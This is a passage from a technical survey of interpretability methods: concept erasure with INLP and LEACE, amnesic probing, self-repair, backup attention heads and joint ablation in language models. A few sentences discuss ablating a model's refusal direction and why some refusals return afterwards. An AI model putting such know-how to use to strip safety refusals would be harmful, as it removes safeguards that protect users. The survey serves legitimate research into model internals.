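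| | GRU | 100 | 0.349 | 0.853 | 0.028 |

These are averages over four training runs. In nine of the ten rows, the relative drop was between 0.78 and 0.98, while the drop from ablating random subspaces never exceeded 0.039. Ablating the directions together removed most of the task performance, even though each had looked unimportant on its own.

Not every row shows that the network needed the concept. Mamba-2 gives the cleanest evidence, because its new probes were close to chance, which is 50% for parity and 16.7% for permutation. In the LSTM, a new probe could still read parity with 86% accuracy, but the network had almost entirely lost the ability to report it. Since much of the information about parity was still there, the logic of the refit check implies that the network depended on the removed directions.

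The experimental setup also partly explains the large drops. The probed concept was the task's answer, and in eight of the ten rows the erased layer was always the last. Little more than an output layer follows, and it computes weighted sums of the activation. After erasure, no weighted sum contains the answer, so the output layer can hardly produce it.

Bracket depth is more informative here because the erased layers came earlier in the network. INLP reached its limit of 100 directions every time, and erasing random subspaces of that size lowered scores by 0.31 to 0.64, so Jiang also compared the networks at 32 directions. Erasing 32 INLP directions lowered the transformer's score by 0.83, compared with 0.04 for a random subspace. The scores of the two Mamba designs fell by 0.56 and 0.67, compared with 0.03 or less for random subspaces. The LSTM and GRU results are weaker evidence because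 erasing random subspaces lowered their scores by 0.28 and 0.14.

One Mamba network trained on parity still solved the task after INLP had removed 23 directions and left a new probe at 51.4% accuracy. INLP was applied at the last layer, so later layers cannot have restored the answer. Perhaps a normalisation step before the output exposed information that was not linearly readable, or the new probe missed a remaining linear copy of the answer. Jiang does not find the cause and cautions that results varied widely between training runs.

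Erasure was harder in pretrained language models. Jiang fine-tuned Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, which both have 768 dimensions, on parity and bracket depth, and let INLP remove up to 256 directions. Only 4 of 16 runs reached chance. On parity, the new probe's average accuracy was 54% in Pythia and 64% in Mamba. The relative drops were 0.71 and 0.89, compared with 0.024 and 0.013 for random subspaces. Jiang treats the drops as lower bounds on the drop that complete erasure would cause, but they may overstate the concept's importance, since the 256 directions may have held other information the task needs.

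In the same Mamba model, patching, a sufficiency test, had a much larger effect than ablating a single direction. Ablating the probe's direction at the last layer reduced performance on parity by 0.02%. Jiang also copied the activation at one position of the second-to-last layer from a clean run into a corrupted one, which closed 97.5% of the gap in the right answer's logit. Patching replaced all 768 dimensions, including every copy of the answer, whereas ablation removed only one. The ablated direction was also a poor choice, because activations varied no more along it than along a random direction.

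### Amnesic probing

Jiang's procedure builds on *Amnesic Probing* (2020), in which Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues used INLP to test which grammatical information a language model relies on. They erased one property at a time from the final activations of BERT, a model that predicts words from the text on both sides, and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. Without erasure, it was right 94% of the time, because the input in this experiment included the word to be predicted.

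| Property erased | Probe accuracy before erasure | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
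| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe can easily detect a property that the model doesn't use. Probes identified the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, but erasing that information did not hurt the model's performance. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much erasure hurt performance.

When Elazar and colleagues hid the word BERT had to predict, erasing information about its broad part of speech mainly affected grammatical words. Accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In some sentences, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "a" with "final".

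The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because INLP removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random dimensions did almost as much damage. Elazar and colleagues also gave the model the correct labels back and retrained its output stage. Accuracy recovered fully for broad part of speech but reached only 74% for grammatical relations, which suggests that the erasure also removed other information.

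*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of these experiments with INLP and two methods that remove fewer directions. Mean projection removes one direction per class, the difference between that class's average and the average of the rest. LEACE, described below, removes at most one per class. The table gives word accuracy after erasure, with the accuracy after removing an equal number of random directions in brackets.

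| Property erased | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% (4.7%) | 79.5% (94.0%) | 86.8% (93.7%) |
| Detailed part of speech | 14.6% (4.9%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 71.0% (94.0%) |
| Broad part of speech | 73.0% (90.2%) | 86.9% (94.1%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

For two of the three properties, INLP did less damage than removing random directions, so the large drops it caused are not evidence of what BERT uses. The other two methods removed only 12 to 45 directions, and removing random subspaces of that size did almost no harm. All three methods reduced probes to about the accuracy of guessing the most common class, but the two that removed fewer directions suggest a much smaller role for grammar than INLP does.

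### LEACE and its guarantee

*LEACE* (2023) explains why so few directions are enough. It proves that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation. This holds for every convex loss, including the logistic regression loss. A linear predictor's average output for a class depends only on that class's average activation, and under a convex loss, the average loss is never lower than the loss at the average output. So if every class has the same average activation, the predictor does no better than a constant.

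For a yes-or-no concept, ablating the difference of means can erase the concept linearly, because it leaves the two groups with the same average. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one mean projection hid gender about as well as many rounds of INLP. The number of directions INLP needs is therefore not the number of copies of the concept in the model. Jiang ablated probe directions, so those results do not show that a concept stays linearly readable after ablating its difference of means.

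The guarantee applies only to the layer, token positions and kind of prompt used to compute the averages. Arditi and colleagues took their refusal vector from one layer and ablated it at every layer, but the difference of means may point in a different direction at the other layers. A refit check at those layers would show whether harmfulness is still readable there.

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the class averages equal while moving the activations as little as possible. Its general formula is

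r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the overall average. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P projects onto the directions that then correlate with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a yes-or-no concept, this simplifies to

r(x) = x − [w·(x − μ) / (w·δ)] δ

where δ is the difference of means, Σ is the covariance of all the activations and w = Σ⁻¹δ. Up to its length, w is the ideal probe direction that Marks and Tegmark derived. LEACE thus measures the concept along the probe's direction and removes it along the difference of means.

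The earlier six-prompt example shows how this differs from ablation. There, δ is (2, 0) and the probe's direction is (1, −1).

| Concept | Original activation | Probe direction ablated | Difference of means ablated | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| present | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | (0, 1) | (2, 1) |
| present | (4, 2) | (3, 3) | (0, 2) | (3, 2) |
| absent | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
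| absent | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (2, 1) |
| absent | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | (0, 2) | (3, 2) |

After ablating the probe's direction, the group averages are (2, 2) and (1, 1), and a new probe can still classify four of the six prompts correctly. Ablating the difference of means or applying LEACE makes the groups identical. The ablation sets the first coordinate of every activation to zero, while LEACE moves each activation by only 1 and keeps the variation unrelated to the concept. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that removing a steering direction is equivalent to LEACE when activations average zero and vary equally and independently in every direction. Real activations rarely meet these conditions.

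### Nonlinear copies

Two groups can have the same average and still be distinguishable. Suppose a component z is 0 when the concept is absent and is −1 or 1 with equal probability when it is present. Both averages are zero, so LEACE changes nothing. But an MLP in a later layer could recover the concept by computing ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z), which equals 1 when the concept is present and 0 otherwise.

Even a linear rule can do better than guessing on this example, because the guarantee concerns loss, not accuracy. If half the prompts contain the concept, a rule that labels it present whenever z exceeds 0.5 is correct 75% of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a related point about ranking-based measures and also tests erased activations with nonlinear classifiers.

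Nonlinear copies occur in real data. After INLP reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 49.3% on the GloVe vectors, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a small MLP that recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. A different nonlinear classifier did no better than chance, so one classifier's failure does not show that the information is gone. Jiang found that MLP probes were at most 0.75 percentage points more accurate than linear ones at the layers where the answer became readable. But Jiang compared them before erasure, when the linear probes were already above 99%, which left almost no room for a nonlinear copy to raise accuracy. On bracket depth, the gap in Mamba's first layer was about 6 points, which suggests that part of the information there was nonlinear.

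Attempts to erase nonlinear information have had limited success. The method in *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) could block one type of nonlinear classifier, but other types still recovered gender. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) found that several later methods also leave recoverable information. Its own method hides this information better by gradually transforming the activations into a new representation. A new classifier can be trained on that representation, but the later layers of an existing language model were trained on the old one. *LEACE* conjectures that no method can block every nonlinear classifier without damaging other information, unless researchers know in detail how the data arose.

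### Removing other concepts by mistake

Erasing a concept can also remove other information. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, studied concepts that correlate with the task, such as gender in a dataset for predicting people's professions. They proved that a probe for gender can put weight on profession even when the gender features alone allow perfect accuracy. This happens if profession helps separate the examples closest to the probe's boundary. Projecting out the probe's direction then mixes the two features, and repeating the process can remove both.

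In experiments, INLP removed more of the task's features as the correlation between the concept and the task label rose, until the main classifier's accuracy fell to chance. INLP did some damage even when that classifier did not use the concept. A drop in accuracy after INLP can therefore make an unused concept look necessary.

Comparing an ablation with the removal of a matched random subspace does not reveal whether the ablation also removed a correlated concept, because the comparison controls for the number of directions and not for what they represent. LEACE can also remove correlated concepts. If 80% of the harmful prompts in a dataset are questions but only 20% of the harmless ones are, making the average activations of the two groups equal also removes part of the difference between questions and other prompts. Using the same proportion of questions in both groups avoids this.

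Correlations can also hide a concept. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that gender may be unreadable across a whole dataset but readable among nurses alone. Suppose activations have the value 1 along a direction for women and −1 for men in one profession, and the reverse in another of equal size. Women and men then have the same average overall, although the direction identifies gender perfectly within each profession. A refit check on the prompts used to measure the behaviour is therefore more informative than one on a broad mixture.

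### Other positions and layers

As with a single direction, later layers can restore an erased concept by copying it from untouched token positions or computing it again.

Elazar and colleagues erased information about broad part of speech at one layer of BERT and trained new probes at the layers after it. When the input words were unmasked and the erasure was in one of the first seven layers, the later probes were only about 6 to 13 percentage points less accurate than they were without erasure. Erasure in later layers reduced accuracy by 17 to 46 points. BERT may have recovered part of speech from the words themselves, since a word's identity, if it survives the erasure, is often enough to infer its part of speech.

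*LEACE* addresses this with concept scrubbing, which erases a concept at every layer in order. It fits an eraser for the first layer, applies it, runs the next layer on the altered activations, and fits the next eraser to that layer's output. Fitting all the erasers to the unaltered model could fail, because each erasure changes the activations that later layers produce.

Scrubbing part-of-speech information from LLaMA-7B raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random subspaces of the same dimension left the loss at 0.69. In Pythia-12B, scrubbing raised the loss from 0.62 to 3.20. That is worse than the 2.66 of a model that predicts tokens only from their overall frequency, so the erasure must have disrupted more than the use of grammar.

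Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, studied Ouro-2.6B, which runs activations through the same 48 layers four times. They ablated the direction for a concept in the prompt that the answer depended on. When they ablated it only in the second pass, all 42 answers that had been correct stayed correct, compared with 71% when they ablated it in the second, third and fourth passes. They attribute the difference to later passes recomputing the missing content.

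Removing a ten-dimensional subspace in the second pass alone left 6 of the 42 answers correct, whereas removing ten random directions preserved at least 87%. The subspace consisted of the ten directions that best reconstructed each activation, so it covered much more than the one concept. The result shows that later passes could not make up for this larger loss, but it does not show how many directions carried the original concept.

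## Why does a behaviour survive when a component is removed?

A behaviour can survive a removal because copies of the concept remain at the ablated layer. It can also survive because the removal changes the input to later components, whose new outputs restore part of what was lost. This second effect, called self-repair, makes a necessity test understate how much the component contributed in the normal run. Researchers have studied self-repair mostly by removing attention heads, whole layers or single neurons, and much less by removing concept directions.

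### Direct and total effects

A component can raise an answer's logit directly, if its output points along the vector that the model uses to compute that logit, or indirectly, by carrying information that later components use. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) separates the two. The direct effect of changing a component is the change in the logit when every other component keeps its ordinary output. The total effect is the change when later components recompute their outputs, as they do in an ordinary ablation.

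The final residual stream is the sum of everything the components wrote. If component i wrote the vector cᵢ, w is the vector for the answer's logit, and S is the factor by which the model divides the stream before computing logits, then, apart from a constant,

logit = (w·c₁ + w·c₂ + … + w·cₙ) / S

The term w·cᵢ/S is the direct contribution of component i. Zeroing the component removes this term, and if nothing else changed, the logit would fall by the same amount. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore measure

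self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the total effect and ΔDE is the change in the ablated component's own direct contribution. Suppose a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. If the logit fell by 0.9 instead, the result would be −0.4, a sign that later components needed the head's output and did worse without it. Repair and breakage can also cancel and give zero.

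A positive value does not reveal how the repair came about. McGrath and colleagues describe two simple circuits in which a later component's output is added to x, the output of an earlier one. Here they are with x = 3:

| Circuit | Run | Earlier component | Later component | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | ordinary | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| | x ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup | ordinary | 3 | 0 | 3 |
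| | x ablated | 0 | 3 | 3 |

In both circuits, ablation removes a direct contribution of 3 and leaves the sum unchanged, so the formula gives a self-repair of 3. The circuits can be distinguished only in the ordinary run, before the ablation. The later component is already cancelling x in the erasure circuit, whereas in the backup circuit it becomes active only after the ablation.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

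Self-repair was first observed in GPT-2 small, on the task described earlier, where the model has to name Mary as the person John gave a drink to. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced the answer to three late attention heads, called name movers, which attend to the right name and copy it to the output. On average, the model's logit for "Mary" was 3.56 higher than its logit for "John".

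The researchers then ablated all three name movers at once by replacing each head's output with its average over sentences built from the same template but with three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5%.

Wang and colleagues searched the ablated model again and found other heads that now directly raised the model's score for the right name. They called the eight strongest backup name movers. In ordinary runs, four of the eight already behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names, and two favoured the repeated name, which is the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues guessed that the backup behaviour came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network and so encourages it to work with parts missing.

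McGrath and colleagues also found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla-type model from DeepMind that was trained without dropout. Self-repair therefore does not require dropout, though dropout may still have encouraged it in GPT-2.

"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. The experiment ablated each layer's attention or MLP output in turn, replacing it with outputs from 15 other prompts, and measured how every later layer's direct effect on the model's top answer changed. In one example, removing the attention output of layer 18 made attention at layer 20 contribute more. The paper calls this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Many late MLP layers that had been lowering the top answer's logit also lowered it less after the ablation.

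At middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The size of the lost direct effect best predicted the compensation at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variation in the amount of compensation. Almost all of the compensation at that layer came from MLP layers suppressing the answer less, and little came from attention.

Both experiments used narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads on ordinary training text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B, and found self-repair in the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. The repair was incomplete on average, as ablating a head still lowered the correct token's logit. It also varied widely between tokens. For the same head, it could be almost nothing on one token and more than the head's whole contribution on another, in which case the ablation improved the prediction. They concluded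 that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear mechanism.

### Normalisation

Part of the repair happens without any later attention head or MLP. Rushing and Nanda found repair even after removing heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B. Attention and the MLP run in parallel within each layer of that model, so only the final normalisation follows those heads.

Normalisation divides the residual stream by a factor S, which is proportional to the stream's length, and removing a component usually shortens the stream. Suppose two components contribute 2 and 4 before normalisation and S is 10. The logit is (2 + 4)/10 = 0.6, of which the first component contributes 0.2. Removing that component lowers S to 8, so the other now contributes 4/8 = 0.5 instead of 4/10 = 0.4. The logit therefore falls by 0.1, half the 0.2 expected from the removed component's direct contribution.

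In general, if S′ is the new factor,

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

In the example, the first term is 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 and the second is 1.25 × (−0.2) = −0.25, so they sum to −0.1. The first term amplifies what remains of the prediction, so it matters most when other components also support the answer. If the ablated component had supplied the whole logit, the two terms would sum to −logit, and none of the component's contribution would be hidden.

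S falls when the removed output points partly in the same direction as the rest of the stream. Rushing and Nanda checked this for one head of Pythia-160M, on the tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. S fell on 91% of those tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output from other text, on 99% when they replaced it with its average, and on all of them when they replaced it with zero.

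They estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers with each value limited to between 0 and 100%. Elsewhere they describe the 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. In the worked example, normalisation makes up for 50% of the direct effect but accounts for all of the self-repair. They advise treating the figure as evidence that the mechanism matters rather than a measurement of its size.

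### Suppression that eases

Suppose an early component adds x to a logit, and its output causes a later component to subtract 0.7x. Together they add 0.3x. Ablating the early component also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3x instead of x. The difference, 0.7x, is the self-repair. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. It is a partial version of the erasure circuit in the table.

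One study looked in the last MLP layer for neurons that make up for a removed attention head. In Pythia-160M, the neuron that made up for the most on a given token usually lowered the correct token's logit, and lowered it less after a particular head was removed. In Llama-7B, the top neuron out of 11,008 made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect on more than 40% of the tokens examined.

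The researchers picked those neurons after seeing which of thousands had changed the most, so looking only at them overstates how concentrated the repair is. Rushing and Nanda suspect that about 40% of the neurons in the layer changed a little and that these changes mostly cancelled out. The top neurons also varied with the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens.

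An attention head can also suppress a prediction less when an earlier component is removed. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small. After "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love", a word already in the text. In response, the head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". This behaviour explains 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions across general text.

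On the names task, the same head and a similar one in layer 11 lower the logit of the right name, because the name movers are predicting a name that has already appeared. Without the name movers, these two heads suppress the name less. When all three name movers were ablated, this weaker suppression accounted for 39% of the repair from later heads and layers.

Backup heads accounted for much of the rest of the recovery. When the name movers predict a name, the backup heads attend to it less and the suppressing heads attend to it more. Ablating the name movers reverses both changes, so the backup heads add more to the right name's score and the suppressing heads subtract less from it.

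### Dividing up the repair

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) split self-repair on the names task into parts that add up exactly to the total. They zeroed the ten attention heads that did most to retrieve the right name in GPT-2 XL, a larger model from the same family, and measured 0.97 logits of repair.

| Source of the repair | Logits | Share |
|---|---|---|
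| Copy suppression easing | 0.32 | 33% |
| All other heads and MLP layers | 0.51 | 53% |
| Final normalisation | 0.14 | 14% |

In ordinary runs the suppressing heads subtracted 0.41 logits, and most of that suppression disappeared after the ablation. At least a third of the repair therefore came from the weakening of suppression that already existed. The 0.51 is harder to classify because it combines components that added more with components that subtracted less.

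When Gupta and colleagues removed many more heads, the right name still had the higher logit, although the direct contributions predicted that the wrong name would on average. Partial repair can therefore make a behaviour look intact if the experimenter counts right answers instead of measuring logits.

The amount of repair also depends on the model. The researchers compared ablations that each removed 0.5 logits of direct contribution from models in the Pythia family. The remaining components restored about 0.55 logits in the 410-million-parameter model, slightly more than the loss, but only about 0.12 in the 12-billion-parameter model. In ordinary runs, suppressing heads had been subtracting about 1.1 logits in the smaller model and only 0.2 in the larger one, so the larger model could recover less from a reduction in suppression.

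The larger model still had active backups. In a further test, the researchers removed about 0.85 logits of direct contribution from it, and the resulting loss was 0.58 logits. When they also held selected responding heads at their ordinary outputs, the loss rose to 0.88 logits. Yet the net change in direct contributions from all the remaining heads, apart from the suppressing ones, had been only 0.07 logits. Some heads' responses had offset others' or acted through later components.

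### The dose axis

Removing a component compares only two states, its ordinary value and its replacement. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) instead vary the component gradually and measure how later components respond. They argue that apparent self-repair is a fixed relationship between the component and later ones that also operates in ordinary runs.

In one study, four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in one detail. In each model, one or two MLP neurons carried more than half of the margin between the right and wrong answers. A neuron writes a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, into the residual stream, so these neurons act along fixed directions.

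Suppose a core neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. The midpoint m is 4 and the difference Δ is 2 − 6 = −4. On the true statement, setting the activation to v gives the dose

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

| New activation | λ |
|---|---|
| 6, the ordinary value | 1 |
| 4, the midpoint | 0 |
| 2, the partner's value | −1 |
| 0, as in zero ablation | −2 |

On this scale, λ is the neuron's final position, where 1 means no intervention and −1 means a complete exchange with the partner. Zero ablation moves the neuron further than a complete exchange here, to a position that depends on the neuron and the statement.

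Replacing a neuron's activation with its average also gives different values of λ for different pairs. If the average is 4, λ is 0 for this pair, but for a pair with activations of 5.2 and 4.8 it is 2(5 − 4)/(−0.4) = −5. In Ahmad and colleagues' data, averaging put some pairs as far as 5.1 from the midpoint. The same kind of ablation may therefore apply a different dose to each prompt.

To measure the response, the researchers set the core to a chosen λ and then replaced the activation of a later neuron, or of another direction r, with its value on the partner statement at the same λ. The resulting fall in the margin is r's contribution, E. A positive E means that r supports the right answer. They fitted

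E(λ) = own + γλ

where own is the contribution when the core sits at the midpoint, and γ is the change in E per unit of λ. They call a direction with a negative γ a counterweight and one with a positive γ a relay.

One neuron in Gemma-2-9B shows how a counterweight works. On false statements its fitted values are own = −0.10 and γ = −0.73:

- At λ = 1, E = −0.10 − 0.73 = −0.83, so in ordinary runs the neuron works against the right answer.
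- At λ = 0, E = −0.10, and most of the opposition has gone.
- At λ = −1, E = −0.10 + 0.73 = 0.63, and the neuron supports the right answer.

Someone who compared only the first and last states might conclude that a backup had switched on. The measured values at those two points, −0.72 and 0.61, were close to the line. The fit was looser on true statements, where the line was at −1.06 in ordinary runs and the measured value was −1.42.

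### How well the line fits

Ahmad and colleagues chose candidate directions from the models' weights alone, based on whether their output vectors raised or lowered words related to truth and falsity. Of the 81 candidates that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays.

The paper describes these 68 as following the law, but the criterion tested only whether the slope was zero, not whether the response followed a straight line. The researchers tested the shape separately by fitting each line at λ = 1, 0 and −1, then using it, unchanged, to predict new measurements at λ = 0.5 and −0.5. The share of variation the lines explained ranged from 65% in Mistral to 91% in Llama.

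Both new doses lie between doses used in the fit, so other smooth curves could predict them too. A curve through the three original points had about a sixth of the straight line's squared error, so the responses bend slightly. Beyond λ = −1 the responses level off and the line no longer predicts them. The results are good evidence of a gradual response between the two ordinary values, but they provide little evidence about larger displacements.

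Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on the names task in GPT-2 small, using two of the three name movers as the core. Earlier researchers had labelled the heads in that circuit, so Ahmad and colleagues did not choose them. Ten of the labelled heads come late enough for the core to influence them. Seven of these had a reliable slope and a nearly linear response, and all seven were counterweights. The strongest was the copy-suppression head in layer 10, with γ = −0.89, about seven times the size of the next largest. Five of the other six were backup name movers.

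Two of the remaining three heads barely responded. The third, the suppressing head in layer 11, had a curved response. This response became almost straight when the researchers also fixed the suppressing head in layer 10, because much of the core's influence had been reaching the layer 11 head through the layer 10 head.

### Already present or switched on?

In the older account, a backup component stays idle until another component fails. Ahmad and colleagues replace this with a connection that is always active. The two accounts are more similar than they seem, because a negative slope does not require a negative contribution in ordinary runs.

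A backup head with own = 0.6 and γ = −0.6 contributes 0 in the ordinary run (λ = 1), 0.6 at the intermediate dose (λ = 0) and 1.2 after a complete exchange (λ = −1). A switch could match it at both ends but would give either 0 or 1.2 at λ = 0, so only the intermediate dose distinguishes the two. Measuring a component only before and after an ablation can therefore reveal a backup, but not whether it responds gradually.

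McDougall and colleagues' account of GPT-2 small fits this reading. The name movers already inhibit the backup heads' attention to the name in ordinary runs, but the backup heads contribute to the answer mainly after the ablation. For suppressing heads and erasing neurons, both the inhibition and the contribution were present before the ablation.

Whole layers also counteract one another in ordinary runs. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what adjacent layers write to the residual stream across about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, the outputs of adjacent layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, so each layer partly reversed the one before. The reversal grew roughly in proportion to the earlier layer's output, as expected under an anti-erasure account. This reversal cannot explain all self-repair, because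 GPT-2 shows self-repair but is one of the two families without the reversal.

Rushing and Nanda tentatively suggest that backup heads exist because each layer improves on a draft prediction in the residual stream. Several heads may then be able to do the same job, and the first to do it leaves less for the others. In support, they report that backup name movers copy names when given the input that the name movers normally receive. But they note that the model does not seem to compensate for the loss of some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous token.

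None of this rules out true switches, meaning components that have no slope near their ordinary state and become active only after an ablation. Ahmad and colleagues say that such a component would contradict their account, and that their results don't exclude one in other settings. Their evidence, from one true-or-false task and ten heads in GPT-2, is too narrow to support their claim that self-repair has a single explanation.

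Ahmad and colleagues report that normalisation explains at most 4.5% of the change in a later direction's contribution. This figure also looks incompatible with Rushing and Nanda's, but the experiments differed. Rushing and Nanda removed a head's output, which usually shortens the residual stream vector. Ahmad and colleagues moved a neuron towards its value on the partner statement, or beyond it, which sometimes lengthened the vector.

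If normalisation were the only thing that changed, it would multiply every contribution E by the same positive factor g, changing it by (g − 1)E. The 4.5% comes from a neuron in Qwen with an ordinary contribution of −2.86. At λ = −7, g was 0.89, so normalisation alone would change the contribution by (0.89 − 1) × (−2.86) ≈ 0.31, which is 4.5% of the measured change of 6.94. A positive factor cannot change a contribution's sign, so normalisation cannot explain the counterweights that changed sign. Ahmad and colleagues state that their limit does not apply to deletions. The 14% in GPT-2 XL is a better guide for deletions, though it comes from one model and one task.

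### From components to concept directions

The distinction between direct and total effects applies equally to directions, but the formula for self-repair may be of little use for them. It compares the total effect with the direct contribution to the logits, and a concept direction from a middle layer may act almost entirely through later layers. McGrath and colleagues saw this pattern in whole early layers, which had large total effects and almost no direct effects. An experimenter would instead need to measure how removing such a direction changes later components' contributions to the behaviour.

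Normalisation should also help a behaviour survive ablation. As in the earlier example of an offset, when ablation removes a large component from the residual stream, normalisation amplifies everything that remains, including any other support for the behaviour.

The dose scale also applies here. In the same example, the component averaged 52 with the behaviour and 50 without it. The midpoint is 51 and Δ is −2, so correcting the component to 50 gives λ = −1, while directional ablation to zero gives λ = 2 × 51/(−2) = −51. Even if later components responded linearly between 50 and 52, we could not reliably extrapolate their response to a dose that large.

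After a head or neuron is removed, a backup head can write a replacement signal along the same direction. Directional ablation at every layer removes that signal too, so any repair has to reach the output along other directions.

Whether removing a direction triggers repair depends on whether later components read that direction. McDougall and colleagues tested this for the direction that directly raises the right name's logit. They intervened on the name movers, removed that direction from the resulting change in output, and passed the rest to later heads. Most backup heads responded about as strongly as before, so something else in the name movers' output was controlling them. Ablating only that direction might therefore not activate these backups, even though ablating the name movers does.

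Later layers could also weaken the effect measured in a sufficiency test by counteracting the added vector. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that correction by the next layer helps explain why steering vectors often have to be very large to work. They found that the next layer cancels changes in some subspaces and reinforces them in others, so its effect on a steering vector would depend on the vector's direction.

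The core-neuron experiments in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* come closest to testing directions, because each neuron writes along a fixed vector. But holding one neuron fixed does not remove what other components write along that vector, whereas directional ablation removes everything written along it. Ahmad and colleagues conjecture that the refusal direction has counterweights whose release explains why some refusals return after ablation, but they did not test this. McGrath and colleagues left open whether the Hydra effect occurs for features as well as layers, and these experiments do not settle it. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) proves that measuring each component in the intact model can fail to distinguish dormant backups from irrelevant components, so a search for counterweights to a concept direction could also miss any backup that is silent in ordinary runs.

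## How can backup pathways be found?

Removing components one at a time can miss a backup, because a backup matters only once the component it replaces is gone. Joint ablation removes two or more components at once. Suppose removing A costs 0.1 on some measure of the behaviour, removing B also costs 0.1, and removing both costs 0.9. If the two acted independently, removing both would cost about 0.2. The difference is their interaction:

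interaction = joint cost − cost of A − cost of B = 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.7

Removing B causes a drop of only 0.1 while A is present, but 0.8 once A is gone. The difference, 0.7, measures how much each component masks the effect of removing the other.

The results for the backup heads in GPT-2 small are close to these proportions. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that the model preferred the right name by 2.57 logits. Removing the three name movers reduced this margin by 0.28, removing the eight backups reduced it by 0.30, and removing all eleven reduced it by 1.30. The interaction between the two groups is therefore 0.72.

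A positive interaction is typical of an OR gate. The earlier toy gates give a different sign for each type:

| Gate | Cost of removing A₁ | Cost of removing A₂ | Cost of removing both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| OR | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ADDER | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

Some researchers use "redundancy" for the negative case. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested all 15 pairs of six attention heads in a small physics transformer. For one pair, the damage from removing each head separately totaled 2.244, but removing both together did only 0.732. The paper calls this pair strongly redundant, but if one head had been a backup for the other, the joint damage would have been larger than the total.

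The interaction also depends on the measure. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026), removing 21 heads together from a model that processes images and text changed many of its answers, and 85.5% of those answers could not be changed by removing any single head. But single removals still shifted the logits by 0.2 to 1.7, so the result could come from many small contributions to one sum rather than from extensive backup.

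Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a common measure of how much a model's output probabilities change, can mislead in the same way because it grows roughly with the square of a small change in the logits. If two heads each shift a logit by the same small amount and their effects add, removing both produces about four times the divergence of removing one, or twice the sum of the separate divergences. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) removed ten heads that contribute to sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The joint divergence was 0.963 times the sum of the separate ones for one form of sycophancy and 1.27–1.48 times for the others. Ratios of that size are weak evidence of backups.

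### Why pairs and rankings fall short

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, which form 523,776 pairs. Testing every pair could still miss a backup, because if any one of three components is enough for a behaviour, removing two of them does not impair the behaviour.

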